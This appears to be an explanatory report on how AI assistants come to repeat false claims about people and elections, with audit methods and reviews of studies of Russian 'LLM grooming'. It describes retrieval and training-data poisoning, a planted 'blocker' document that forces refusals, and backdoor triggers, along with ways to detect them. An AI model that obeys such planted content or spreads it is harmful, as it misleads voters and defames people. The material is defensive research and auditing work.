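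As with training data, this rule would suppress a true story that only one local paper had covered. Attackers can also exploit a system's caution. Tan and colleagues describe an attack in which a single planted "blocker" document makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. If a court really had convicted Velling, her supporters could publish contradictory reports until the assistant declined to discuss it. An official record should therefore outweigh any number of unsupported pages.

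### What companies do after a complaint

Companies often act only after someone reports a problem. In June 2026, OpenAI removed the fake Russell & Bromley shops and copies of another retailer, Dunelm, from its search index after Ask Silver reported them, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. TechSpot adds that users can report suspicious sites through a form. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that the removal was permanent but that OpenAI hadn't specified long-term measures against new copies.

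Removing a page from an index covers only the reported address and doesn't help people who have already read the false answer. A developer can get more from each report by tracing which page caused the answer, then looking for other sites with the same owner or text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats tracing as a separate stage of defence.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that tied two publishers to scams. The Decoder (2026) explains that the court treated the overview as Google's own content, so the rules that protect search engines when they list other people's pages didn't apply. Google had not corrected the claims after a formal demand from the publishers, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). The court rejected Google's argument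 that people can check the answers for themselves.

Such a ruling is attractive to Velling because she wouldn't have to find the stranger. But it is an interim decision, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. The false claims arose because Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. A court might rule differently on an overview that accurately summarised a false report and named its source.

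### What site owners, editors and public figures can do

The cheapest protection is for the original owner to keep the domain. Even at $20 a year, another ten years would have cost the *Courier*'s last publisher $200. Automatic renewal helps only if the payment card still works and the reminders go to an address on another domain. An owner who can't keep the domain could offer it, with the archive, to a library or a university.

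A domain also needs a page on it. A page explaining that Russell & Bromley had closed, with a link to its new owner, would have given search engines a genuine result to show instead of the fake shops that Landymore described. A similar notice on the *Courier*'s site could state when the paper closed and where readers can find its archive.

Editors of other websites can reduce the residual trust that a buyer inherits by replacing broken links to the *Courier* with links to archived copies of the articles. A program that looks only for error messages will miss links to resold domains, so editors should start with links to organisations they know have closed.

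Public figures can publish accurate information where a false claim would otherwise fill a gap. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites more to missing information than to deliberate manipulation, and Lawfare likewise links the problem to limited credible coverage. Velling could publish a dated page with the prosecutors' closing letter, the case number and the building contract. Her site is an interested source and should count for only one vote, so she should also ask the prosecutors and the town council to publish the documents themselves.

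Publishing a denial too early may draw attention to a rumour that few people have seen. She can prepare the page in advance and release it if the claim starts to appear in answers. Before reporting such an answer, she should save the exact question, the date, the full answer and the cited addresses, because the answer may be different next time. She should send the report to both the assistant's developer and the search engine, since either may hold the listing that leads to the *Courier*'s page.

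## Testing a system for slanted claims about a person

Velling's saved answer proves only that the assistant repeated the bribe report once. To find out how often that happens, and whether the assistant would accuse any small-town mayor it was asked about, an auditor has to ask many questions, about other people as well as Velling, and score the answers by rules written beforehand.

### Fixing the claims and the evidence

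The auditor lists each claim next to the evidence on it. For Velling, the list might include the bribe, the prosecutors' investigation and an invented award for honesty. The prosecutors' letter closing the case shows that they found nothing, so a correct answer about the bribe is that no evidence supports the accusation. The investigation did happen, so the auditor checks whether answers leave out how it ended. The auditor uses the award to test for slant in her favour.

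Each claim should be narrow enough to check. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), which puts the same political questions to several models in several languages, asked whether Marine Le Pen's party is pro-Russian. The model Grok 4.6 began every answer with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French. But the answers in both languages mentioned the party's ties to Russia, and the French ones used a narrower meaning of "pro-Russian". "Is Velling corrupt?" is also too broad, because the answer depends on what "corrupt" means. A question that is easier to check is "Did Velling take money from the builder who won the contract?"

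### Asking the questions

The auditor asks about each claim in three forms, because a model may handle one well and another badly.

| Form | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What should people know about Nora Velling, mayor of Eastmere? Did she take a bribe? | Whether ordinary users get the claim |
| Leading | Isn't it true that Velling took money from a builder? | Whether a hint is enough to get agreement |
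| False premise | Why did Velling take the builder's bribe? | Whether the model notices that the question assumes something false |

The two neutral questions should go into separate chats, since the second would otherwise affect how the model treats the first.

A Policy Genome study reported by Euronews (2026) found that the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain disinformation. In a later test, in September 2026, Policy Genome asked the model Qwen3.7 Plus why the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled. In two of the three test rounds, its Russian answers acknowledged the annulment, while its English and Romanian answers said it hadn't happened. On a differently worded question, its English answers were right every time, so one wording isn't enough to judge a model's answers in a language. The project checks accuracy separately from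 consistency, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every language.

Translations should stay close to the original and include the same details. When Policy Genome asked about Russian interference in French presidential elections, GPT-5.6 Sol left out attacks on prospective 2027 candidates in all three French answers but mentioned them in the other languages. The question didn't specify an election year, which may explain part of the difference.

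Each question needs a new chat, so that earlier messages can't influence the answer. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbots and elections, recommends working without logging in where possible. For automated tests, it used the same location, browser and software settings each time and asked the questions at regular intervals. It used Dutch internet addresses to get the answers a Dutch user would see. The auditor should also record the model's version and the date, and repeat the test on every assistant that matters. *Stochastic lies*, an earlier audit of three chatbots, found major differences between them in accuracy and in how often they debunked false claims.

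### Comparable people as controls

Suppose an assistant says "yes" to the bribe question in 18% of its answers about Velling. If it also says "yes" in 15% of its answers about unaccused mayors of similar towns, it probably invents accusations against obscure mayors in general, and removing the *Courier*'s page would change little. If the rate for the other mayors is 1%, the cause is more likely specific to Velling.

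The controls should be mayors who match her in size of town and amount of news coverage, and preferably in party and sex. The auditor should choose them before seeing any answers. It also helps to include a mayor who was investigated and cleared, and one who was convicted. Without the convicted mayor, an assistant that denied every accusation would appear accurate. A published report should leave out the names of the unaccused mayors, or it may become a page that links them to bribery.

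### Search on and search off

Asking every question with search on and again with search off helps locate the fault.

| Search off | Search on | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know | Repeats the claim | The pages the assistant fetched |
| Repeats the claim | Rebuts it | The model's training, or a guess by the model |
| Repeats the claim | Repeats the claim | Training and pages both |
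| Doesn't know | Rebuts it | No fault found on this question |

In the second and third rows, the controls help distinguish accusations learned in training from guesses. If the accusations are guesses, they should appear about as often for the other mayors as for the mayor in question.

Ordinary search results are a useful comparison. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories to chatbots and search engines. They counted a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. If a search for Velling failed in this way, people who never used an assistant would see the same false report, and the remedy would have to include getting accurate pages published.

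### Scoring the answers

Four scores cover most answers.

| Score | What it covers in the bribe example |
|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | The answer states or implies as fact that Velling took a bribe |
| Mentions it without correction | The answer refers to an accusation or investigation and leaves out the denial and the outcome |
| Rebuts it | The answer calls the accusation unsupported, or gives it together with the outcome or her denial |
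| Does not know | The answer reports finding nothing reliable and accuses her of nothing |

The auditor should count refusals separately, because an assistant that refuses every question repeats no false claims but is useless to a voter.

Combining the first two scores can cause disputes that have little to do with the facts. NPR counted an answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the false story in any way, but Google objected that many of these answers gave useful context and links. Both positions are reasonable, and readers can apply either standard if the auditor publishes the two scores separately. Counting citations of bad sites is a poor substitute for scoring the answers, because the chatbots tested in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* mostly flagged the Kremlin-linked sites they referenced as unverified or disputed.

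Two people should score every answer without knowing each other's scores, which assistant wrote the answer, or whether search was on. The auditor can replace each mayor's name with "the mayor" so that the scorers can't tell Velling from a control mayor who hasn't been accused.

The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers they agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each person uses each score. Suppose they agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%.

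| | Repeats | Mentions | Rebuts | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer | 20 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Second scorer | 24 | 16 | 104 | 56 |

Chance agreement is 36.4%, calculated by multiplying the two counts in each column, adding the results and dividing by 200². Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.364) / 0.636, or 0.76. By common rules of thumb, a value above 0.6 is usable and one above 0.8 is good.

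Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all answers get the same score. If both scorers mark 95% of answers as rebuttals, they will agree on about 90% by chance, so actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. The scorers should discuss their disagreements after finishing and clarify the rules, but the auditor should report the kappa from before that discussion.

### CivilNet's test in Armenia

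In March 2026, faked videos showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, the fact-checking unit of the Armenian news outlet CivilNet asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him. It asked each chatbot twice in each of three languages, Armenian, Russian and English, and got 24 answers. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that 11 of them confidently said yes.

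The observed rate is 45.8%, but 24 answers are a small sample. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if someone repeated the test many times:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 11 wrong answers out of 24, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 46.4% plus or minus 18.5 points, or about 28% to 65%. That rules out errors being rare, but the sample is too small to show whether the chatbots were wrong a third of the time or more than half.

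Even that range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 24 answers as independent. A chatbot asked the same question twice in Armenian may well give the same answer both times. If the second run always matched the first, there would be only 12 independent answers, and the interval would be about 22% to 71%.

The question about artists was part of a larger test, in which CivilNet collected 504 chatbot answers about seven false narratives aimed at Armenia before its June 2026 election. It used neutral questions, leading questions that contained a false premise, and instructions to write an article in a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst. The chatbots produced what CivilNet called direct propaganda in 7.2% of cases with neutral questions, 4.2% with leading questions and 53.3% with role instructions.

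Eleven of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions were about artists. The other six narratives produced one wrong answer, out of the 144 neutral answers the test was designed to collect. An auditor who reported only the average would miss how well the chatbots did on most claims and how badly they did on one. CivilNet suggests that the chatbots did better on leading questions because a model recognises an openly false premise more easily. That may be right, but the difference could also reflect the artists narrative more than the wording, since that narrative produced nearly all the neutral errors.

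An auditor should report results from role instructions separately, because a hostile article about Velling written on request is weak evidence of how the model would answer a resident's plain question. Hovhannisyan and colleagues also give a rate for each chatbot across all three kinds of prompt, from 14.6% for Claude to 36% for Gemini. Claude accounted for 18 of the 25 refusals, so its rate may be lower partly because it declined to write articles.

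Two language models scored each answer, and CivilNet's staff then reviewed the results. This method is practical for 504 answers, but a reviewer who has seen a score may hesitate to overrule it. Staff could measure this effect by scoring a random sample without seeing the models' scores.

### What the Armenian result cannot show

The count of 11 does not show why the chatbots made the claim. They may have picked it up from the videos and posts about them, or by misreading articles that debunked them. They may also have guessed, since many prime ministers have critics among famous artists. In the answers that CivilNet describes, Claude named the singer Serj Tankian, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. Neither of the two musicians in the faked videos is among these three, which fits guessing somewhat better than direct copying.

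The evidence that the answers were false is also limited. CivilNet looked for criticism by these artists and found none, which is a good reason to fault a confident "yes". But the claim that some famous artist has criticised him would be true if even one forgotten interview contained such criticism. A question about Mustaine by name would be easier to check and more closely tied to the fakes.

Further tests could narrow down the cause. An auditor could ask the same question about the prime ministers of Georgia and Moldova. A similar rate of yes answers would suggest guesswork. The auditor could also ask the original question, with search off, of a model whose training data ends before March 2026. If that model also says yes, the videos can't be the reason.

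### How many answers are enough

When no answer repeats the claim, the 95% upper limit on the true repetition rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. With 24 clean answers, the true rate could still be about 12%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean answers.

Comparing Velling with the controls takes more answers when the difference is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs about this many answers in each group:

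n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the assistant accuses Velling in 20% of answers and the controls in 5%, about 73 answers per group are enough. If it accuses her in 10%, about 430 per group are needed.

A plan for Velling might use three claims, three question forms, and two languages, with search on and off and ten runs of each combination, for a total of 360 answers. Including five other mayors raises the total to 2,160. At a minute per answer, each scorer would need 36 hours. If that is too much, cutting runs is better than cutting question forms, because ten answers to the same question are likely to resemble one another.

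The auditor should also keep some questions unpublished. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, they no longer produced an AI summary, and NPR quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that some of Google's answers had already changed. Repeating the same questions would show only whether the companies had dealt with those questions, so the auditor needs new ones to test whether the product has improved.

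### Swapping names in an open-weight model

Anyone can download a model with open weights, which are parameters its developer has published. An auditor can then calculate the probability the model assigns to a sentence without waiting for the model to generate it. This is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because the product is extremely small, software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

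*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that, in its swapped-name tests on companies, the models trained without planted text preferred the attacker's company in 51.3% to 56.5% of cases. An auditor therefore can't treat every score above 50% as a sign of poisoning.

People's names cause a further problem. A model may find any sentence with "Velling" in it improbable just because the name is rare. The solution is to put the name in the opening words and compare two endings that don't contain it. After "When the builder offered money, Mayor Nora Velling", the auditor measures the probabilities of "accepted it" and "refused it" and calculates

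s = ln P(accepted it) − ln P(refused it)

The auditor does the same for 19 comparable mayors, changing only the name and averaging over several sentences. Suppose Velling's score is −0.9 and the average for the others is −2.4. The model still gives refusal a higher probability in her case, but the odds of "accepted" against "refused" are about 4.5 times as high for her as for the average of the others (e^1.5). If nothing set her apart, she would still have a 1 in 20 chance of the highest score among the 20 mayors, so that result would be suggestive but not conclusive. Comparing her with 99 other mayors would reduce the chance to 1 in 100.

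A high score may also come from honest reports of the investigation, so this test also needs a comparison with the mayors who were investigated and cleared. A shift in probability may never show up in an answer, so ordinary questions are still needed alongside the test. Developers of closed models usually don't let outsiders calculate the probability of a given sentence. The nearest substitute is to have the model pick between the two endings many times and count its choices.

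### Tracing an answer to its source

If the assistant searched the web, the auditor starts with the pages it cited. The most useful evidence is a detail that appears in only one source, such as an invented sum or a misspelling of the builder's name. If the answer and the false *Courier* share such a detail, the answer is much more likely to have been copied from it than if they share only the word "bribe".

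A page that appears in the search results may not have affected the answer. Policy Genome found Russian state or state-linked media in the saved search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers and for none of the 98 matching English ones, but warns that this doesn't prove a model read or used those sources. Some of the saved lists were also incomplete.

Policy Genome's *Case* (2026) compares one such page with the answers Mistral Medium 3.5 gave when asked, in Russian, whether Armenia's 2026 election had denied voters a real choice. In two rounds, the search returned the same article from a site under EU sanctions. One answer largely agreed with the article's arguments and repeated them in the same order, which is good evidence that the model used the article. The other answer cited international observers, said that voters had a real choice, and attributed the article's arguments to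 "some analysts", which shows that retrieving a page doesn't determine how the model uses it.

A developer can test whether a page is causing the accusation by running the question many times with the page and many times without it. If the accusation appears in 14 of 20 answers with the *Courier*'s page and one of 20 without it, the page is almost certainly responsible. Someone outside the company can't remove a page from a closed assistant's results and has to compare texts instead.

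To trace an answer that a model wrote without search, an auditor needs the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word. The tool uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. It finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index where the phrase could be, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

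Exact matching fails when the model rewords what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each renamed variable broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. A paraphrase of the bribe report would probably leave similar fragments, such as "took a bribe from", that occur in thousands of articles.

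A match shows that a passage was in the training data, but other documents may have affected the answer more. With closed models, the auditor usually can't establish even that the passage was in the training data. Searching a public archive such as Common Crawl can show that a crawler saved the false report, but not that the developer kept it in the training data.

Influence scores, which developers can also use to filter training data, can identify documents that shaped a model's answer even if their wording doesn't match it. Calculating the scores requires the model's parameters and training documents, so only the developer can do it for a closed model. Since the scores are estimates, a developer should check them by retraining a small model without the highest-scoring documents and asking it the question again.

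### Behaviour that needs a trigger

An ordinary audit, no matter how many questions it includes, will miss a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. But if the trigger is Velling's name or the subject of the building contract, ordinary questions will activate the backdoor.

Testing every possible trigger phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at 1,000 prompts a second.

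With open weights, software can instead search for words that sharply raise the probability of a particular output, such as the accusation against Velling. The auditor has to guess what the attacker planted. The search also produces false alarms, because it can find odd strings that make even a clean model write almost anything. Running the same search for the control mayors helps identify these, since a planted trigger for Velling should be much shorter or more ordinary than the strings found for them. Other methods look for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations, but they generally need examples of the bad behaviour or a clean model for comparison.

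These methods generally work best when the trigger is short and fixed, the target is known, and the auditor can examine the model's parameters. They are much less reliable when the trigger is a writing style, a date or a combination of subjects. With a closed model, an outsider can do little more than try likely phrases. Finding no trigger is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and records of where the training data came from may be a better guide.

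## Telling an influence campaign from a gap in news coverage

An auditor who traces an accusation to the false *Courier* knows which page the assistant used, but not why it was written. The stranger may have written it for language models or only for human readers, and the assistant may have used it because it found nothing better. Researchers disagree about the same question in the much larger case of Russian propaganda. Whether a campaign tried to influence models is a separate question from whether it succeeded.

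### The Pravda network

In February 2024, Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed a group of websites now known as the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper *Pravda*. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) reports that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites. They contain no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, which makes a few sources look like many.

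The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 3.6 million articles from the Pravda network in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Digi24's *Internetul, inundat de dezinformare din partea rețelei Pravda, aliniată Rusiei* ("The internet, flooded with disinformation by the Russia-aligned Pravda network") gives a lower figure for 2024, about 6,000 a day, and a peak of 23,000 a day in May 2025. Output has since fallen on at least one site. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* ("Millions of news items as food for chatbots"), the German broadcaster NDR found that the German-language site had published over 800,000 articles in three years. That averages about 730 a day, but in June 2026 the site published only about 100 a day.

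Few people seem to read these articles. The American Sunlight Project found the sites so awkward for human visitors that it thought they existed mainly to spread text to automated systems. It called this LLM grooming, which means mass-publishing pages to influence language models more than human readers. Its researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

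Unread pages are weak evidence of that intent. A contractor paid per article or an operator hoping to rank in ordinary search results would also produce them. Euromaidan Press also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who fled to Russia. He told officials in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian officials had heard the idea, but not that TigerWeb acted on it.

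### The leaked Social Design Agency files

The evidence of intent is more direct for the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 leaked files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, for the Bloomberg article *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*. The files describe plans for encyclopedia-like websites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence human readers and chatbots.

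One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, was for a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, where an election was due on 7 June. Operators would make the site rank well in search engines and add Russia-friendly claims to its most-read pages. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* says one aim was for systems such as ChatGPT to answer questions about political figures in line with Kremlin interests. The article also gives a target of more than 50,000 Wikipedia-style websites, though "websites" may be a mistake for "pages".

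According to a planning document from January 2026, a project aimed at Germany had already created 200,000 web pages. The document set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using them to "train" six AI platforms. An outsider can't train ChatGPT in the technical sense, so "train" may mean getting ChatGPT's search to find the articles. The figure of 200,000 is hard to check because the document doesn't name the websites.

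The files also cover a false story about Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, that resembles the bribe report about Velling. In June 2025, a French-language website claimed that he had bought a mansion in Marseille for €3.1 million. The Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian fact-checking outlet, found that the claim was baseless and that the site operated from the United States. In the leaked correspondence, someone using a pseudonym calls the story a success. According to an internal report, 17 agents spread it and it got about 10.6 million views, compared with 1.1 million for material debunking it.

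The agency reported these figures itself and had a reason to impress its clients. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The view counts also measure an audience on news sites and social media, not an effect on any model.

JAMnews reports that the leak appears to have come from hackers, who could have altered or added documents. Some outside evidence supports the files. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that their web host had recently suspended. The sites date from January, before the April proposal, so they may belong to an earlier stage of the project. The Marseille story had also circulated, and fact-checkers had exposed it before the leak, although a forger could have read about it. The files' dates are weaker evidence because anyone can edit metadata. These matches make it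 unlikely that someone invented the whole collection, but they don't verify each document.

### Questions built from false stories

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, the first widely reported attempt to measure the Pravda network's effect, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of responses, gave no answer in 18.22% and debunked them in 48.22%. These percentages fit a total of 450 responses (151, 82 and 217), which would mean three questions per story for each chatbot. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* ("AI falls for Moscow's avalanche of fake news") adds that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

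*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. It also says NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. If so, the 33.55% figure is too high even for the questions NewsGuard asked.

NewsGuard also publishes a more general measure of false information in ten leading chatbots. Prompt Media's *Modelele lingvistice mari, noul câmp de luptă al războiului informațional rusesc* (2025) ("Large language models, the new battlefield of Russian information warfare") reports that this measure rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The measure isn't limited to Pravda's claims, so the increase doesn't show that the network became more effective.

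NewsGuard's test with NPR in July 2026 had better results. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions, giving 180 answers. NPR reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

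The remaining quarter included "muddled" answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI's caveat that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. The July test used different stories, chatbots and scoring from the 2025 audit, so the difference between 33.55% and about 25% isn't a reliable measure of progress.

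*GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, studies a single operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group, created it, and the EU has sanctioned it. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% used its claims without warning readers about the source. Internetua's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) ("Study: AI reproduces Russian fakes") adds that 52% rebutted the claims. In one answer, a Mistral model confirmed a false story linking senior Ukrainian officials to cryptocurrency mining at state power stations, and cited the Foundation as its source.

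A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts the result of roughly one in six but attributes it to leading questions about invented stories. It also disputes that the study proved the operators had designed their sites for AI. Miller's evidence that they did includes the finding that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. If that means the common page setting that lets search engines quote any amount, it proves little, because ordinary pages use it too, including *Insurance Journal*'s reprint of Bloomberg's article.

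### Questions about thinly covered events

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested whether chatbots cite Pravda because coverage elsewhere is thin. In April 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in English. They used four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, so each question produced 32 answers.

| Type of claim | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
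|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific, found only on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Pravda appeared only when the questions were narrow, as the data-void explanation predicts. However, the test included only three broader questions, each repeated 32 times.

Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of these, but Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other false answers may have come from other pages, training data or guesses.

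For its October 2026 study, the Global Disinformation Index chose only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, but these figures include answers that attributed the claim or went on to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%).

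Mistral was also inconsistent. When the Global Disinformation Index asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. If the researchers asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions. The study shows that models do badly in data voids, but because all its topics were thinly covered, it doesn't show how much worse they do there than on well-covered topics.

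### Questions about an election

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a NATO-accredited research organisation in Riga, ran the largest study, which concerns Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. StratCom at first suspected deliberate poisoning. In September 2026, its director, Jānis Sārts, said that someone had most likely targeted language models in connection with the election, according to Jauns.lv's *Sārts brīdina* ("Sārts warns"). His staff had asked several models more than 50 questions and found that Russian propaganda influenced up to 40% of the Russian-language answers but very few of the Latvian ones. A test in another country found no such influence, which suggested that the cause was specific to Latvia.

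The full study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), reached a different conclusion. It analysed 18,263 answers about the Latvian election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, measuring how often an answer cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced. It then compared the results with answers about Sweden's election that year. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* gives a combined total of 31,739 answers for the two countries.

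| Language of the question | Latvian election | Swedish election |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| English | 9.8% | No more than 0.6% |
| Latvian or Swedish | 4.0% | No more than 0.6% |

Arabic and Somali answers about Sweden also stayed at or below 0.6%, so the problem was not common to all minority languages. Russian-language answers often cited hostile-state sources for Sweden as well as Latvia, which weakens the argument Sārts made in September. Jauns.lv doesn't name the earlier comparison country, so the two tests may not conflict directly. Even so, one clean comparison with about 50 questions was too little evidence to establish targeting.

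Exposure did not increase as the election approached, so the timing didn't suggest a campaign either. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues concluded that most of the difference came from how assistants retrieve sources. They attributed the higher Latvian figure partly to a Russian-language media environment that Russia has spent years trying to influence. The choice of questions may also have contributed, because the two elections raised different issues.

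The Pravda network supplied only 44 of the 4,531 hostile-state citations (1%), so blocking it alone would have removed almost none of them. Assistants more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik, the online encyclopedia Ruwiki and long-established Russian-language sites. The 1% figure may understate how often the network's claims appeared, because Pravda republishes state media and an assistant may cite the original article.

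Topic and wording also mattered. Hostile-state sources appeared in 54.3% of answers about history, language and minorities. They appeared in 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, but in 56.7% of answers to a neutral question about minority-language rights. Russia comments on this subject often, so its foreign ministry may simply have published many pages that match the question.

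The four assistants differed widely on Russian-language questions about Latvia.

| Assistant | Answers citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 57.5% |
| Claude | 41.4% |
| Google AI Overviews | 20.0% |
| OpenAI Search | 16.8% |

Gemini did best in an earlier and much smaller test. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists asked each of five chatbots four questions. Four of the five cited Russian-funded or Kremlin-aligned sources, Gemini least and Grok most. Four questions are too few for a reliable ranking, and companies also change how their assistants search.

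Assistants rarely explained what kind of source they were using. Of 773 answers that relied on selected Russian state media, 42 (5.4%) named the outlet in the main text. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe the answers as generally factual. They also caution, according to UA.News' *34.6% of Russian AI responses in Latvia cited hostile sources*, that the figures alone don't show that assistants repeated disinformation or changed voters' views. For example, an answer that quoted the Russian foreign ministry and then refuted it would still count towards the 34.6%.

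A count of citations can also miss sources. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so its researchers had to work out Claude's sources from the text. The share of Russian-language answers that drew on such sources could therefore be higher than 34.6%.

### Why the figures differ

The audits' headline figures range from 5% to 71%, mainly because they measure different things.

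| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False stories spread by Pravda | Repeating the story | 33.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | False stories from three countries | Failing to debunk it clearly | About 25% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Broad and narrow Pravda claims | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | The same claims | Citing Pravda | 8% |
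| Miller and colleagues | Claims from one operation | Serving the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Thinly covered claims | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% |

NewsGuard's 33.6% and StratCom's 34.6% don't confirm each other, because NewsGuard counted false answers and StratCom counted citations in mostly factual answers. In CivilNet's test in Armenia, one false narrative produced nearly all the errors on neutral questions, which shows how much the choice of one question can affect the result.

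The subject of the questions also affects the results of broader audits. Anchor Change, a newsletter about technology and politics, describes an audit by Forum AI in which about 15% of all chatbot answers cited state-controlled foreign media, compared with 35% of answers to questions about foreign policy. An auditor could therefore more than double the result by asking only about foreign policy.

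The StratCom and Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) results on language can both be right, because StratCom's biggest difference was between Russian and the other languages, and ISD did not test Russian. In 2025, ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, the language of the question made little difference, but the topic made a large one.

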